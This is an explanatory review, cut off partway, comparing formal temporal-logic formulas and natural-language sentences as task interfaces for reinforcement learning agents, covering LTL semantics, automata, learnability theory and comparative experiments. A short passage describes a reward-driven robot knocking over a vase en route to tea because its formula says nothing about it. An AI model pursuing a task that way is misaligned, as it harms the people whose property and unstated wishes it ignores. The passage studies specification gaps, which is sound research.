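# Formal formulas or natural language: how to tell a multitask agent what to do

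## The two interfaces and what is being compared

A multitask agent is a robot or a piece of software that can carry out many different tasks, so someone has to tell it which one to do. The task interface is the form in which the agent receives the task. People who build learning agents mostly write the task either as a formula or short program in a formal language, where fixed rules determine what every expression means, or as a sentence in an ordinary language such as English. Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL), now a common formal choice, in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Work on agents that follow written instructions goes back at least to 2006, and it was a research area with its own standard problems by the time *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* appeared in 2019.

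Supporters of formulas expect them to make an agent more systematic and predictable on tasks outside its training. Supporters of natural language point out that nobody has a formula for many requests, and that many people cannot write formulas. Both claims are hard to test because agents that take formulas usually differ from agents that take sentences in several other ways.

### One policy for many tasks

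Most of the research uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step, the world is in some state s, the agent chooses an action a, and the world moves to a new state. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. A task-conditioned policy, π(a | s, ψ), also takes the task ψ as input, so giving the same network a different ψ changes its behaviour without retraining.

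Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2025), in *Learning Task-Conditioned Policies with Natural Language and Graph Embeddings of Formal Specifications*, write the aim as maximising

J(π) = Pr[τ ⊨ ψ],

where ψ comes at random from some distribution of tasks, τ is the sequence of events that results when the agent pursues ψ, and ⊨ means "satisfies". The distribution matters, since a policy can have a high J and still fail on every task of a rare kind. The symbol ⊨ matters too. It presupposes some way of deciding whether a given stretch of behaviour fulfilled the task. A formula comes with one. For a sentence somebody has to supply it: a human judge, a hand-written check or another model.

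### Linear temporal logic

LTL formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts such as "the agent is standing on token 2". A labelling function L takes the state of the world and returns the set of propositions that are true in it. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes this function as a collection of event detectors and assumes, as most of this literature does, that the detectors make no mistakes. That assumption is harmless in a grid world, but in a kitchen a detector has to recognise from camera images whether the stove is off, and an error there affects every formula that mentions the stove.

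The grammar fits on one line:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | X φ | φ U ψ

A formula is thus an atomic proposition p, or a larger expression that combines smaller formulas with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "next" (X) or "until" (U). Its truth depends on a sequence σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, …, where σᵢ is the set of propositions true at step i. "Not" and "and" have their usual meaning. The rest works as follows:

- p holds at step i if p is in σᵢ.
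- X φ holds at step i if φ holds at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j, now or later, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.

Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, define "eventually" and "always" in the standard way, using "until" (U) and "not" (¬). F φ ("eventually φ") stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") stands for ¬F ¬φ, meaning that φ never fails. "Or" (∨) is defined from "not" and "and". F(red ∧ F green) therefore means reach red and after that green, F red ∧ F green means reach both in either order, and G ¬blue means never touch blue.

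The formal "until" is stricter than the English word because φ U ψ is false if ψ never happens. In English, "wait here until the bus comes" does not imply that a bus will come.

### Progression and automata

Whether an agent has fulfilled "red, then green" depends on its past. An agent that observes only its present surroundings cannot determine whether it has already been to red, so something has to keep track of where it has been.

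One method is progression, which rewrites the formula after every step so that only the unfinished part remains. An atomic proposition becomes true or false according to the current labels. "Not" and "and" pass the rewriting on to their parts, and X φ simply loses its X. The interesting rule is the one for "until":

prog(σ, φ U ψ) = prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ (φ U ψ))

The formula "φ until ψ" is satisfied if ψ holds at the current step, or if φ holds now and the whole formula is satisfied from the next step on. Vaezipoor and colleagues give the agent a reward of 1 when the formula becomes true, −1 when it becomes false and 0 otherwise. The episode ends in either of the first two cases. They also proved that an optimal policy that sees only the current state and the progressed formula achieves as much reward as one that sees the entire history.

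The other method is an automaton, a finite graph with a start state, transitions that depend on the current labels, and a set of accepting states. The automaton reads a sequence of events by moving through the graph, and it accepts exactly the sequences that fulfil the task. A deterministic finite automaton is enough for tasks that succeed or fail after finitely many steps. For tasks without an end, such as visiting two offices over and over, researchers use Büchi automata, which accept a run if it passes through accepting states infinitely often. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), notes that every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton. To keep track of the task, the agent only needs to remember the automaton's current state.

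### How a task becomes an embedding

A neural policy takes numbers as input, so both a sentence and a formula have to become an embedding, a vector that a network computes from them. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) describes a typical procedure for text. The software splits the sentence into word pieces, adds an end-of-text marker, and runs them all through a pretrained language model. In each layer, the vector for a piece can draw only on that piece and the ones before it. The marker comes last, so its vector can draw on the whole sentence. The final layer's vector for the marker is the embedding, which has 2,560 numbers in the version with four billion parameters.

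Formulas need a different kind of encoder. Vaezipoor and colleagues turn the formula into its syntax tree, with a node for each operator and proposition. A graph neural network passes information up from the leaves, and the resulting 32-number vector at the root is the embedding. Yalcinkaya and colleagues encode the automaton instead. Their network passes messages along the transitions as many times as there are states, and the start state's final vector is the embedding. They train it to give two automata the same vector if and only if the automata accept the same behaviour. A general text encoder is meant only to place sentences with similar meanings near each other.

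Manganaris and colleagues point out that methods that embed a formula give up the formal soundness of the specification in exchange for the flexibility of a learned model. The formula still defines success exactly, and a program can still check the result, but nothing guarantees that the network acts on what the formula means.

### One task through both interfaces

Yalcinkaya and colleagues use a grid world with numbered tokens scattered over it. Take the task "go to token 2 while avoiding 3, then go to 4 while avoiding 5", and let t2 stand for "the agent is on token 2", and so on. As a formula:

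(¬t2 ∧ ¬t3) U (t2 ∧ (¬t5 U t4))

The automaton has four states. From the start state q₀, token 2 leads to q₁ and token 3 leads to a rejecting state. From q₁, token 4 leads to the accepting state and token 5 to the rejecting one. Any other cell leaves the state unchanged, and the automaton never leaves the accepting or rejecting state once it gets there.

Suppose the agent steps on an empty cell, then on token 2, then on token 4.

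| Event | Formula after the step | Automaton | Sentence and embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (¬t2 ∧ ¬t3) U (t2 ∧ (¬t5 U t4)) | q₀ | full sentence, 2,560 numbers |
| Empty cell | (¬t2 ∧ ¬t3) U (t2 ∧ (¬t5 U t4)) | q₀ | same sentence, same numbers |
| Token 2 | ¬t5 U t4 | q₁ | same sentence, same numbers |
| Token 4 | true | accepting | same sentence, same numbers |

When the agent reaches token 2, the rule for "until" gives two branches. The first is the right-hand side of the formula, t2 ∧ (¬t5 U t4), which reduces to ¬t5 U t4 because t2 is now true and the agent is on neither 4 nor 5. The second would carry the old obligation forward, but it requires ¬t2, which is now false, so it disappears. If the agent had stepped on 5 at the third step, the formula would have become false.

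The ¬t2 at the front looks redundant and is easy to leave out. The template that Vaezipoor and colleagues use to generate avoidance tasks would yield ¬t3 U (t2 ∧ (¬t5 U t4)). After the agent reaches token 2, that version progresses to (¬t5 U t4) ∨ (¬t3 U (t2 ∧ (¬t5 U t4))), and the second alternative lets the agent step on 5, go back to 2 and try again. So a formula has one meaning, but the person who wrote it may have intended another. The English sentence, by contrast, is ambiguous about whether token 3 is still forbidden once the agent has reached token 2. Under the formula, it is not.

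The main practical difference, shown in the last column of the table, is whether the instruction is updated as the agent makes progress. Given the labels, a short program updates the formula and the automaton after every step. The sentence and its embedding don't change, so an agent that has only those must work out how far it has got from memory or from what it can see. Yalcinkaya and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by using the automaton to track progress for the language agent too. After each step, the program progressed the automaton and used it to look up the sentence for the remaining task, something like "go to token 4 while avoiding token 5", and the text model then embedded that sentence. A person can also track progress, by giving the next instruction only when the agent has finished the last.

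### What counts as systematic

Systematic generalization is success on new combinations of parts that the agent has met separately in training. For example, a person who understands "get wood" and knows what iron is will also understand "get iron" (León, Shanahan and Belardinelli, *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) takes an older example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, that anyone with the rules to understand "John loves Mary" must understand "Mary loves John". *Compositional Generalization with Grounded Language Models* (2024) describes the usual test, which keeps the items the same in training and testing and changes only how they combine.

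Researchers have used words like "compositional" for several other abilities. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, attributed part of the disagreement about neural networks to this varied usage, and built separate tests for recombining known parts, handling inputs longer than any in training, and coping with synonyms. For agents, it helps to distinguish four cases. Suppose training covered "2 while avoiding 3" and "4 while avoiding 5". Then "2 while avoiding 5" is a new combination, and a chain of six such steps is a longer task. A token numbered 11, or a door, is a new object and brings a new word. "Keep off 3 on your way to 2" is a paraphrase of the first instruction.

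The two interfaces differ in how well they handle these four cases. A new object needs a new detector in the labelling function before any formula can mention it. Vaezipoor and colleagues used a fixed set of propositions in their main experiments and reported only preliminary trials with unseen ones. A pretrained text encoder can process the new word immediately, although the policy may not be able to act on the resulting encoding. Formulas have the advantage with paraphrase. Many different formulas are equivalent, but Yalcinkaya and colleagues reduce every automaton to its smallest form, so the policy receives the same graph for equivalent tasks. English has no such normal form. A result about one of the four cases is therefore weak evidence about the other three.

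### The case for each, and for both

The case for formulas is largely about training. Vaezipoor and colleagues argue that training agents on language does not scale, because someone must build a large set of instructions by hand for every environment, each with its own reward function. With LTL, a few lines of grammar generate the tasks and progression supplies the reward. One of their two task families contains over 970 million tasks and the other over 5 × 10³⁹, and deeper formulas would add more without limit. Jackermeier and colleagues add that a formula's syntax exposes the task's structure to the learner, and that well-defined semantics suit safety-critical settings, where a task should have only one reading. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) notes that the possible combinations of a robot's skills multiply far faster than anyone can record demonstrations.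 Its method learns the basic behaviours from demonstrations and combines them according to a formula provided only once the robot is in use.

The argument for language is that users already know how to write it, can use its whole vocabulary, and can rely on what a pretrained model already knows. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, presents an agent that plays 3D video games from written instructions and is built around Gemini, a large pretrained model. Its training in the games used English, but it also follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin. It reads an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree. When a user sends it to the house the colour of a ripe tomato, it goes to the red one, even though nobody defined a proposition for ripe tomatoes.

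That openness made success harder to verify, as the formula camp predicts. Contractors explored the games and suggested most of the tasks for reinforcement learning, and each task needed a function to verify success. For evaluation tasks that no program could easily score, five people watched a video of each attempt. The openness came from changing the language encoder, since the agent's predecessor, SIMA 1, also took instructions in English. SIMA 1 had learned its language encoding from scratch and could handle only the vocabulary of its training data.

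A third group combines the two interfaces, in different ways. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-VLA*, give one policy two task inputs. One is a sentence, such as an instruction for a drone to circle a table. The other is a formula in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with numerical thresholds and time limits, which requires the drone to keep a set distance or return before a deadline. They argue that the formula should not replace the sentence. The design assumes that the two never conflict, which someone would have to ensure in practice. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral dissertation at Brown University, starts with a natural-language instruction, which pretrained models turn into explicit constraints that a planner can use and a person can inspect. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Language-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Inside-out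 Task Language Development and Translation*, had earlier tried a middle way. They argue that the variety of human wording makes it harder for a policy to learn the task, so they had the system develop its own compact task language and translated sentences into it.

### Four things that change together

Replacing formulas with sentences usually changes four parts of an agent at once: how the task is represented, how it is updated during an episode, which network encodes it, and where the training tasks come from. A difference in success rates could come from any of them. *Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026), a benchmark for agents that follow LTL, separates the first three into modules so that researchers can vary one and hold the others fixed. The same division works for agents that take language, with the origin of the training tasks added as a fourth part.

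The notation is the part everyone sees: symbols with a fixed meaning on one side, and on the other words that may have several.

The encoder turns the notation into a vector. It may be a small graph network trained only on automata, or a text model with billions of parameters trained on most of the written internet. The encoder can change while the notation stays the same, as happened between SIMA 1 and SIMA 2.

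Progress tracking shows the policy what remains to be done. Formula agents generally rely on a program that supplies either the whole remaining formula or, as in the system of León and colleagues, only the next piece. Language agents more often have to remember their progress themselves. But either interface can be used with or without a tracker. Vaezipoor and colleagues also trained an agent on formulas that were not updated as it made progress, and Yalcinkaya and colleagues gave their language agent an updated sentence at every step.

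For formal formulas, a grammar generates the training tasks and a program checks the results to assign reward. People do most of this work for natural language, writing instructions and judging results. The source of tasks and reward determines how many different tasks an agent practises on and how often its reward is wrong.

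## What theory says each interface can state and check

Long before anyone trained an agent on LTL formulas, logicians had proved which tasks LTL can express, how a program can check them, and how large the matching automata can grow. English has no comparable theorems because nobody has precisely defined what every English sentence means.

### Which tasks LTL can state

LTL can express exactly the same properties as first-order logic over sequences. A first-order statement can refer to individual steps, as in "there is a step at which the agent is on red, and a later step at which it is on green", but it cannot refer to arbitrary sets of steps. *Languages recognised by finite semigroups* (2020) presents the full theorem for finite sequences, which combines results by Schützenberger, McNaughton and Papert, and Kamp. Star-free expressions define the same properties. These are regular expressions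 that may use "not" but lack the star, the operator for unlimited repetition. All such properties are aperiodic, meaning that once a block of events has occurred often enough in a row, one more occurrence does not change whether the property holds. *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) relies on the equivalence between LTL and star-free properties for infinite sequences.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues mention a task that is not aperiodic: toggle a light switch an even number of times before leaving the room. Every further toggle reverses the verdict, however many came before. An automaton needs only two states to keep track of it:

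```
                  toggle
              ------------->
start --> ((even))        (odd)
              <-------------
                  toggle
```

The double brackets mark the accepting state, and a step without a toggle leaves the state unchanged.

*Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (Wolper, 1983) proved that LTL cannot express this kind of property. Wolper's own example was "p holds at every even-numbered step". He considered sequences in which p holds for i steps, fails once and then holds forever. A formula with n "next" (X) operators has the same truth value on all of these sequences with i > n, but the property is true when i is odd and false when i is even, counting steps from zero. The proof is by induction on the formula. An X moves the evaluation one step along the sequence and uses up one of the n operators. "Always" and "until" also depend on later starting points, but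 their subformulas have the same value at each of those points as long as more than n steps remain before the failure.

*On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert, 2022) states a broader version that covers the light switch directly. If a block of events repeats i times between a fixed beginning and a fixed ending, a formula that nests its temporal operators at most n deep has the same truth value for every i > n. When the block is a single toggle and the ending is the agent's exit, a formula of depth 3 has the same value after four toggles as after five. A deeper formula can distinguish four from five, but it still can't distinguish between numbers of toggles greater than its own depth. If the agent can toggle the switch at most ten times, the problem disappears, because a formula can list the permitted numbers.

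Formal interfaces can get around LTL's inability to express parity in several ways. Wolper extended the logic with operators built from grammars, which let it express every regular expression without making satisfiability harder to test. A robot may need only another detector. If the labelling function reports whether the switch is in its original position, ¬leave U (leave ∧ original) states the task. An agent can also take automata as input instead of formulas, and Manganaris and colleagues note that automata over infinite sequences are strictly more expressive than LTL.

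Finite automata cannot compare two unbounded counts because they have a fixed number of states. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) describes an extension of temporal logic that can express these comparisons, such as #a − #b = 0, which means that a and b occur equally often.

English expresses both conditions in a few words. But an agent that has only the sentence must still count the toggles, and *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) proves that one idealised class of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, cannot recognise parity. The theorem does not cover every transformer, but it suggests that a more expressive notation may only move the difficulty into the network that reads it.

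### What needs a new proposition

People rarely ask for parity. They more often ask for things that no combination of temporal operators can express, because the formal language lacks the necessary proposition.

Suppose someone asks a household robot to tidy the living room. The formula F tidy ("eventually tidy") is well formed, and its automaton has two states. All the difficulty is in building the labelling function that detects "tidy", because it has to draw a sharp line where people see none. The formula is exact only because it leaves the vagueness of "tidy" to this function.

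An LTL formula is either true or false, so it cannot express degrees of quality, such as which of two successful attempts at moving quietly was better. Signal temporal logic partly solves this by using numerical thresholds. Manganaris and colleagues explain that a robustness function gives the margin by which a run satisfies or violates the formula. If the rule is to stay at least 0.5 metres from the table and the robot never comes closer than 0.8, the margin is 0.3. This works for distances and noise levels, but to score how well a table is laid, someone would first have to define a measurement.

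Formulas also have no pronouns. The meaning of "Put it back where it was" depends on what the speaker is pointing at and what happened earlier, so a proposition such as "the blue cup is on shelf 2" can express the request only after someone has worked out what "it" and "where it was" refer to. Similarly, a formula can't express a request for a stapler until the system has a stapler detector.

English has words for all of these, but the words don't define success precisely, so two people may disagree about whether the same room is tidy. Requests that only language can state are therefore often the hardest to check. A sentence can also include information along with the request, as in "fetch the scissors, they're in the second drawer". Yalcinkaya and colleagues suggest that such hints about things the agent cannot observe might allow better policies than an automaton alone, but they leave the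 idea to future work.

### Checking success and comparing tasks

A program can compute whether a run satisfied a formula, but for some tasks it may never get an answer. It can confirm F red ("eventually reach red") as soon as the agent reaches red, but no finite run can refute it while the agent might still get there. It can refute G ¬blue ("never visit blue") as soon as the agent visits blue, but no finite run is enough to confirm it.

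A program can also compare two formulas without running an agent. Formulas φ and ψ are equivalent if no sequence satisfies one and violates the other, so the program checks that φ ∧ ¬ψ and ψ ∧ ¬φ are both unsatisfiable. Wolper reports that satisfiability for LTL is PSPACE-complete. The memory a program needs grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, but every known method can take exponential time. First-order logic can state the same properties, but Wolper notes that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time needed to decide satisfiability for it.

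To check whether two automata specify the same task, Yalcinkaya and colleagues combine them with an exclusive "or". The result accepts exactly the sequences that only one of the two accepts. If it accepts nothing, the tasks are the same, and otherwise any sequence it accepts is a counterexample. They also apply this test to English instructions, but only after a language model has translated each sentence into an automaton, so the test compares one model's translations rather than the sentences themselves.

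A sentence may have several readings. Take a building with a north exit and a south exit, and the instruction "check an exit right after every alarm". In one reading, either exit will do each time. In the other, the agent may choose an exit but must then check the same one after every alarm. With → for "if … then", the two formulas are:

- either exit each time: G(alarm → X(north ∨ south))
- the same exit every time: G(alarm → X north) ∨ G(alarm → X south)

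Suppose the events are alarm, north, alarm, south, and then nothing more. The agent checked an exit immediately after each alarm, so the "either exit" formula is true. The "same exit" formula is false because the agent checked the north exit after the first alarm and the south exit after the second. The instruction alone does not determine whether this run succeeded.

A formal comparison can show when an ambiguity doesn't matter. If the instruction is to check an exit at some point after every alarm, F replaces X in both formulas and they become equivalent, though an English speaker may still hear two meanings. If the alarms eventually stop, the agent's check of an exit after the last one also follows all the earlier ones. If they never stop, the agent has to check at least one of the exits infinitely often, so a check of that exit follows every alarm.

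None of this shows which reading the speaker intended. Someone who writes a formula has to choose a reading, but if they write a sentence instead, whoever interprets it makes that choice, and there may be no record of it.

### How large the automata get

Making a task checkable can require a very large automaton. Boker and colleagues report that, in the worst case, translating an LTL formula causes exponential growth if the automaton is nondeterministic, meaning it may have several possible next states, and double-exponential growth if it is deterministic. Roughly, each state of the nondeterministic automaton records a set of open obligations, while each state of the deterministic one has to record a set of those sets. *The Blow-Up in Translating LTL to Deterministic Automata* proves that no translation avoids this worst case, with a lower bound of 2^(2^Ω(n)), where Ω(n) means at least proportional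 to n. *From LTL to COCOA without Detours* (2024) describes a family of formulas whose length grows in proportion to n while a related type of automaton needs at least 2^(2^n) states, which is 256 for n = 3, 65,536 for n = 4 and more than four billion for n = 5. Limiting tasks to finite sequences does not help, since *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) gives a doubly exponential bound there too.

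Ordinary tasks can also produce large automata. "Visit all n rooms in any order" is a short formula, F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ, but *Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas* shows that its smallest Büchi automaton has 2ⁿ states, one for each set of rooms the agent may already have visited. Ten rooms need 1,024 states and twenty need over a million. But visiting all n rooms infinitely often needs only n + 1 states, because the automaton can wait for a visit to each room in a fixed order and then start again.

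Yalcinkaya and colleagues point out that joining k automata with "and", when each has n states, can produce nᵏ states. Five automata of four states can produce up to 1,024, and ten can produce up to 1,048,576. To avoid this growth, the researchers propose keeping the automata separate and linking them through a special "and" node in the graph. This keeps the input small, but the neural encoder has to learn what the combination means, which an exact construction would have specified.

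How much the automaton's size matters depends on whether the agent needs all of it. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that constructs each state only when it gets there. On one family of navigation tasks, the full automata averaged 1,162 states, and the agent built about seven of them per episode. DeepLTL, an earlier agent by Jackermeier and Abate, constructs the full automaton and then enumerates paths through it, and the number of paths can grow with the factorial of the number of states. On several task families, including one whose automata averaged only 38 states, DeepLTL failed to produce any action within ten minutes. In these experiments, the algorithm that searched the automaton was a bigger obstacle than the automaton's size.

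The 1,024 states for ten rooms represent ten yes-or-no facts about where the agent has been, and an agent that follows the English sentence needs those ten facts too.

Automata can also be the more compact notation. When a deterministic automaton has an equivalent LTL formula, the best general translation that Boker and colleagues could give produces a formula of up to triple-exponential length.

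### What an agent can learn from finite experience

An agent may be unable to learn a task even when a formula defines success exactly. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) studied when a learning algorithm can offer a standard guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The guarantee must hold in every environment, and the number of trial steps may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. They proved that such an algorithm exists for a formula if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true.

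Their example uses two environments and the task F h, "eventually reach h". The agent starts in state g and has two actions. In one environment, action 1 leads to h with probability p, action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. In the other environment, the actions are swapped. An agent that knows which environment it is in can repeat the right action until it reaches h, which happens with probability one. An agent that doesn't know must first observe a transition out of g. The chance of observing one in N attempts is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and until then the agent can only guess which action is right.

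From this they derive the lower bound

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, an algorithm needs at least 161 samples if p is 0.01, about 1,600 if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for every environment. The rest of the proof shows that the same difficulty arises for every non-finitary formula. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on the example and found that the number of samples they needed rose steeply as p fell.

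The theorem covers very simple tasks, such as F(red ∧ F green) and G ¬blue, neither of which is finitary. With a deadline, as in "reach red within 100 steps", the task is finitary and therefore learnable in this sense. Formulas with deadlines are long in plain LTL, where "a holds for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of 100 terms, so researchers have designed more compact languages for them.

Yang and colleagues also list ways to keep an infinite-horizon objective by accepting a weaker guarantee. An algorithm can report the best ε it achieved, though this may be 1, which is useless as a bound. It can assume a known minimum for the transition probabilities, which rules out the arbitrarily small p. Or it can use a relaxed meaning for the operators that approaches true LTL only in the limit.

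If success means ever reaching h, an agent given the English instruction "get to h eventually" faces the same two environments and the same lower bound, so none of this favours English. The difficulty comes from the objective and the unknown environment, not the notation. The theorem also concerns a single formula, so it doesn't establish how well a policy transfers from one formula to another.

### From compositional syntax to compositional behaviour

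Supporters of formulas hope to get that carry-over from the syntax. The meaning of an LTL formula depends only on the meanings of its parts and how the operators join them. They argue that an agent that has learned the parts should therefore be able to handle new combinations.

Compositional semantics gives every new formula a definite meaning, but it does not guarantee that training will produce a network that combines the formula's parts correctly.

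Abate and colleagues provide a useful test of this point. For finite tasks, their agent and the earlier one by Vaezipoor and colleagues both track the same progressed formula, and by their account the two differ only in how they embed it. In a 7 × 7 grid of letters, the success rates were:

| Task family | Vaezipoor and colleagues | Abate and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Small tasks from earlier research | 0.67 | 0.98 |
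| Chains of goals, each with its own letter to avoid | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Chains of goals with one letter to avoid throughout | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| A goal with rules for reacting to events on the way | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The notation and the tracker were the same in both columns, so neither can account for the gap.

The weaker agent had more direct access to the syntax, since its graph network reads the syntax tree. Abate and colleagues instead use hand-designed features. One of them, "trueness", treats each temporal part of a formula as an independent true-or-false variable and measures the share of assignments that make the whole formula true. F r ∧ FG y ("reach r, and eventually stay at y forever") has a trueness of 1/4. Once the agent reaches r, only FG y remains and trueness rises to 1/2, which indicates that r is worth reaching. The measure is crude, since F r ∧ G ¬r also scores 1/4 although nothing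 can satisfy it. But it gives the policy a direct hint about which events bring progress, which the graph network has to learn from reward.

An agent that perfectly understands each part of a formula may still fail the task, because good behaviour does not always divide into the same parts as the formula. Abate and colleagues built a small world with two rooms that the agent enters by one-way conveyor belts. Both rooms contain a parcel, and the choice of room determines whether the agent can then get a hammer or a wrench. The task is F(parcel ∧ F hammer) or F(parcel ∧ F wrench), with equal probability. An agent that receives one subtask at a time sees only "get a parcel", so it has to guess which room to enter and can succeed at most half the time. Their own agent also succeeded only half the time until they added a feature that relates each event to what the task will require afterwards.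 It then learned to choose the right room.

A new combination can also require a skill that none of its parts required. A robot may have learned to carry a full glass and, separately, to open a door. "Keep the glass upright until you are through the door" joins two familiar conditions, but the robot must also know how to open a door with one hand, and understanding how the conditions combine doesn't teach it that. The same objection applies to English, which is also largely compositional.

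### What a task leaves unsaid

A formula constrains only what its propositions refer to. The formula F tea is true if the robot brings the tea, even if it knocks over a vase on the way. A reinforcement learner rewarded only for satisfying that formula has no reason to avoid the vase. If the shorter route runs through the vase, the learner has a reason to hit it, because discounting makes earlier reward worth more.

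People rarely state everything they want. Someone who asks for tea expects the listener to bring it in a cup, fairly soon and without breaking anything, and a competent listener knows this without being told. This is perhaps the best argument for natural language as an interface. A model trained on a great deal of human writing has at least seen what people usually take for granted, and nobody could write all of that down as propositions.

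But listeners can also fill in the wrong wishes. A helper asked to clear the table may throw away papers the owner wanted to keep. A robot told to leave the window open may close it when it starts to rain, even though the owner wanted fresh air. These defaults come from what is usual, so they fail most often for people with unusual needs or in unusual situations. They are also hard to inspect in advance because nobody wrote them down, whereas a reviewer can read a formula and notice that it has no clause about the vase.

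One possible repair on the formal side is to add a standing rule, such as G ¬broken, to every task. Each rule can multiply the size of the automaton and needs a working detector. The rules also protect only what their writers thought to include.

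## Experiments that give the same tasks in both forms

Theory does not settle whether a trained policy behaves better when given its task as a formula rather than in natural language. A direct test is to give agents the same tasks in both forms and hold as much else as possible fixed. Such experiments are rare. Yalcinkaya and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the literature had no experimental comparison of language embeddings with embeddings of formal specifications, and they ran one. Several older experiments come close by comparing sentences with programs, lists of yes-or-no facts or arbitrary codes.

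Ideally, only the notation would change between the two agents, but a network built to read graphs cannot read English.

### Sentences against arbitrary codes

An early result favours language, although the experiment did not compare it with formulas. In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to push coloured objects around a simulated scene until a given statement about them became true, such as "a red ball is in front of a blue cube". A program generated the statements and checked whether they were true. There were 600 instructions, or more than 10,000 with paraphrases and synonyms. A recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, turned each instruction into a vector.

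Other agents received the same instructions in forms that did not show their separate parts. One form numbered the instructions and gave each its own learnable vector, which shared nothing with the others. Another used a network trained to compress each sentence into a vector and reconstruct it. The network reconstructed the sentences without error, so the vectors had lost no information.

With few instructions, the numbered list worked at least as well as sentences. As the number of phrasings grew, the agent with the list got worse while the agent with sentences improved. A third agent received the words but not their order. It learned faster at first, then levelled off at about eight completed instructions per episode, well below the agent that read whole sentences.

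Jiang and colleagues also tested systematic generalization. They trained the agent without any instructions that had "red" in their first half, then tested it on those instructions. The table gives the average number of instructions completed per episode, with a random split of the instructions for comparison.

| Task input | Random split, training | Random split, test | "Red" split, training | "Red" split, test |
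|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 21.50 | 21.49 | 20.09 | 8.13 |
| Code without parts | 6.26 | 5.78 | 7.54 | 0.76 |
| Random behaviour | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The agent given sentences kept about 40% of its performance on the unfamiliar combinations, and the agent given codes kept about 10%. The agent given codes had also done much worse in training, so part of the difference is that it had never learned its task.

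This is good evidence that a policy benefits from a task description with reusable parts, but formulas have reusable parts too, so it isn't evidence against them. A program generated the sentences from a fixed grammar, and each sentence had a function that determined whether it was true, so they were closer to a formal language than to what people type. Even under these favourable conditions, the agent's performance fell by 60% when a familiar word was moved to a new position.

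### Programs with and without an interpreter

*Program Guided Agent* (Sun, Wu and Lim, 2020) compares English with a formal language. The agent acts in a two-dimensional grid inspired by the game Minecraft, where it can collect wood, iron and gold, put them down at given coordinates, build bridges over a river and sell goods to a merchant. The tasks are short programs with conditions and loops. For example, if there is a river, the agent may have to mine wood and build a bridge, and then keep mining gold until none is left.

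Sun and colleagues generated 4,000 programs for training and 500 for testing. A harder test set contained another 500 programs, which averaged 65 symbols instead of 32. Annotators then translated every program into English. The researchers encouraged them to write colloquially rather than line by line, and corrected their spelling and grammar afterwards.

Some agents were end-to-end networks that took the whole instruction as input, either as an English sentence or as a program, and learned to act from reward alone. The LSTM (a type of recurrent network) and the Transformer each had both versions. The Tree-RNN had only a program version because it followed the program's nested structure. All of these networks had a learned memory to help them keep track of their place in the instruction.

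In the agent that Sun and colleagues proposed, by contrast, a hand-coded interpreter turns the program into a tree and goes through it in order. When it reaches a condition, such as whether there is a river, it passes the question to a perception module, which returns yes or no. When it reaches an action, it passes that subtask to the policy as ten numbers: five for the type of action, three for the material and two for the coordinates. The policy never receives the program itself, only one subtask after another, whether the program has two lines or ten.

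The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with standard deviations. The last column is the relative drop from the ordinary to the harder test set.

| Instruction | Agent | Ordinary test | Harder test | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | LSTM | 54.9 ± 1.8 | 32.4 ± 4.9 | 40.9 |
| English | Transformer | 52.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 2.6 | 27.2 |
| Program | LSTM | 56.7 ± 1.9 | 38.8 ± 1.2 | 31.6 |
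| Program | Tree-RNN | 50.1 ± 1.2 | 42.2 ± 2.4 | 15.8 |
| Program | Transformer | 49.4 ± 1.6 | 40.9 ± 1.5 | 17.2 |
| Program | Interpreter, simpler policy | 88.6 ± 0.8 | 85.2 ± 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Program | Interpreter, full policy | 94.0 ± 0.5 | 91.8 ± 0.2 | 2.3 |

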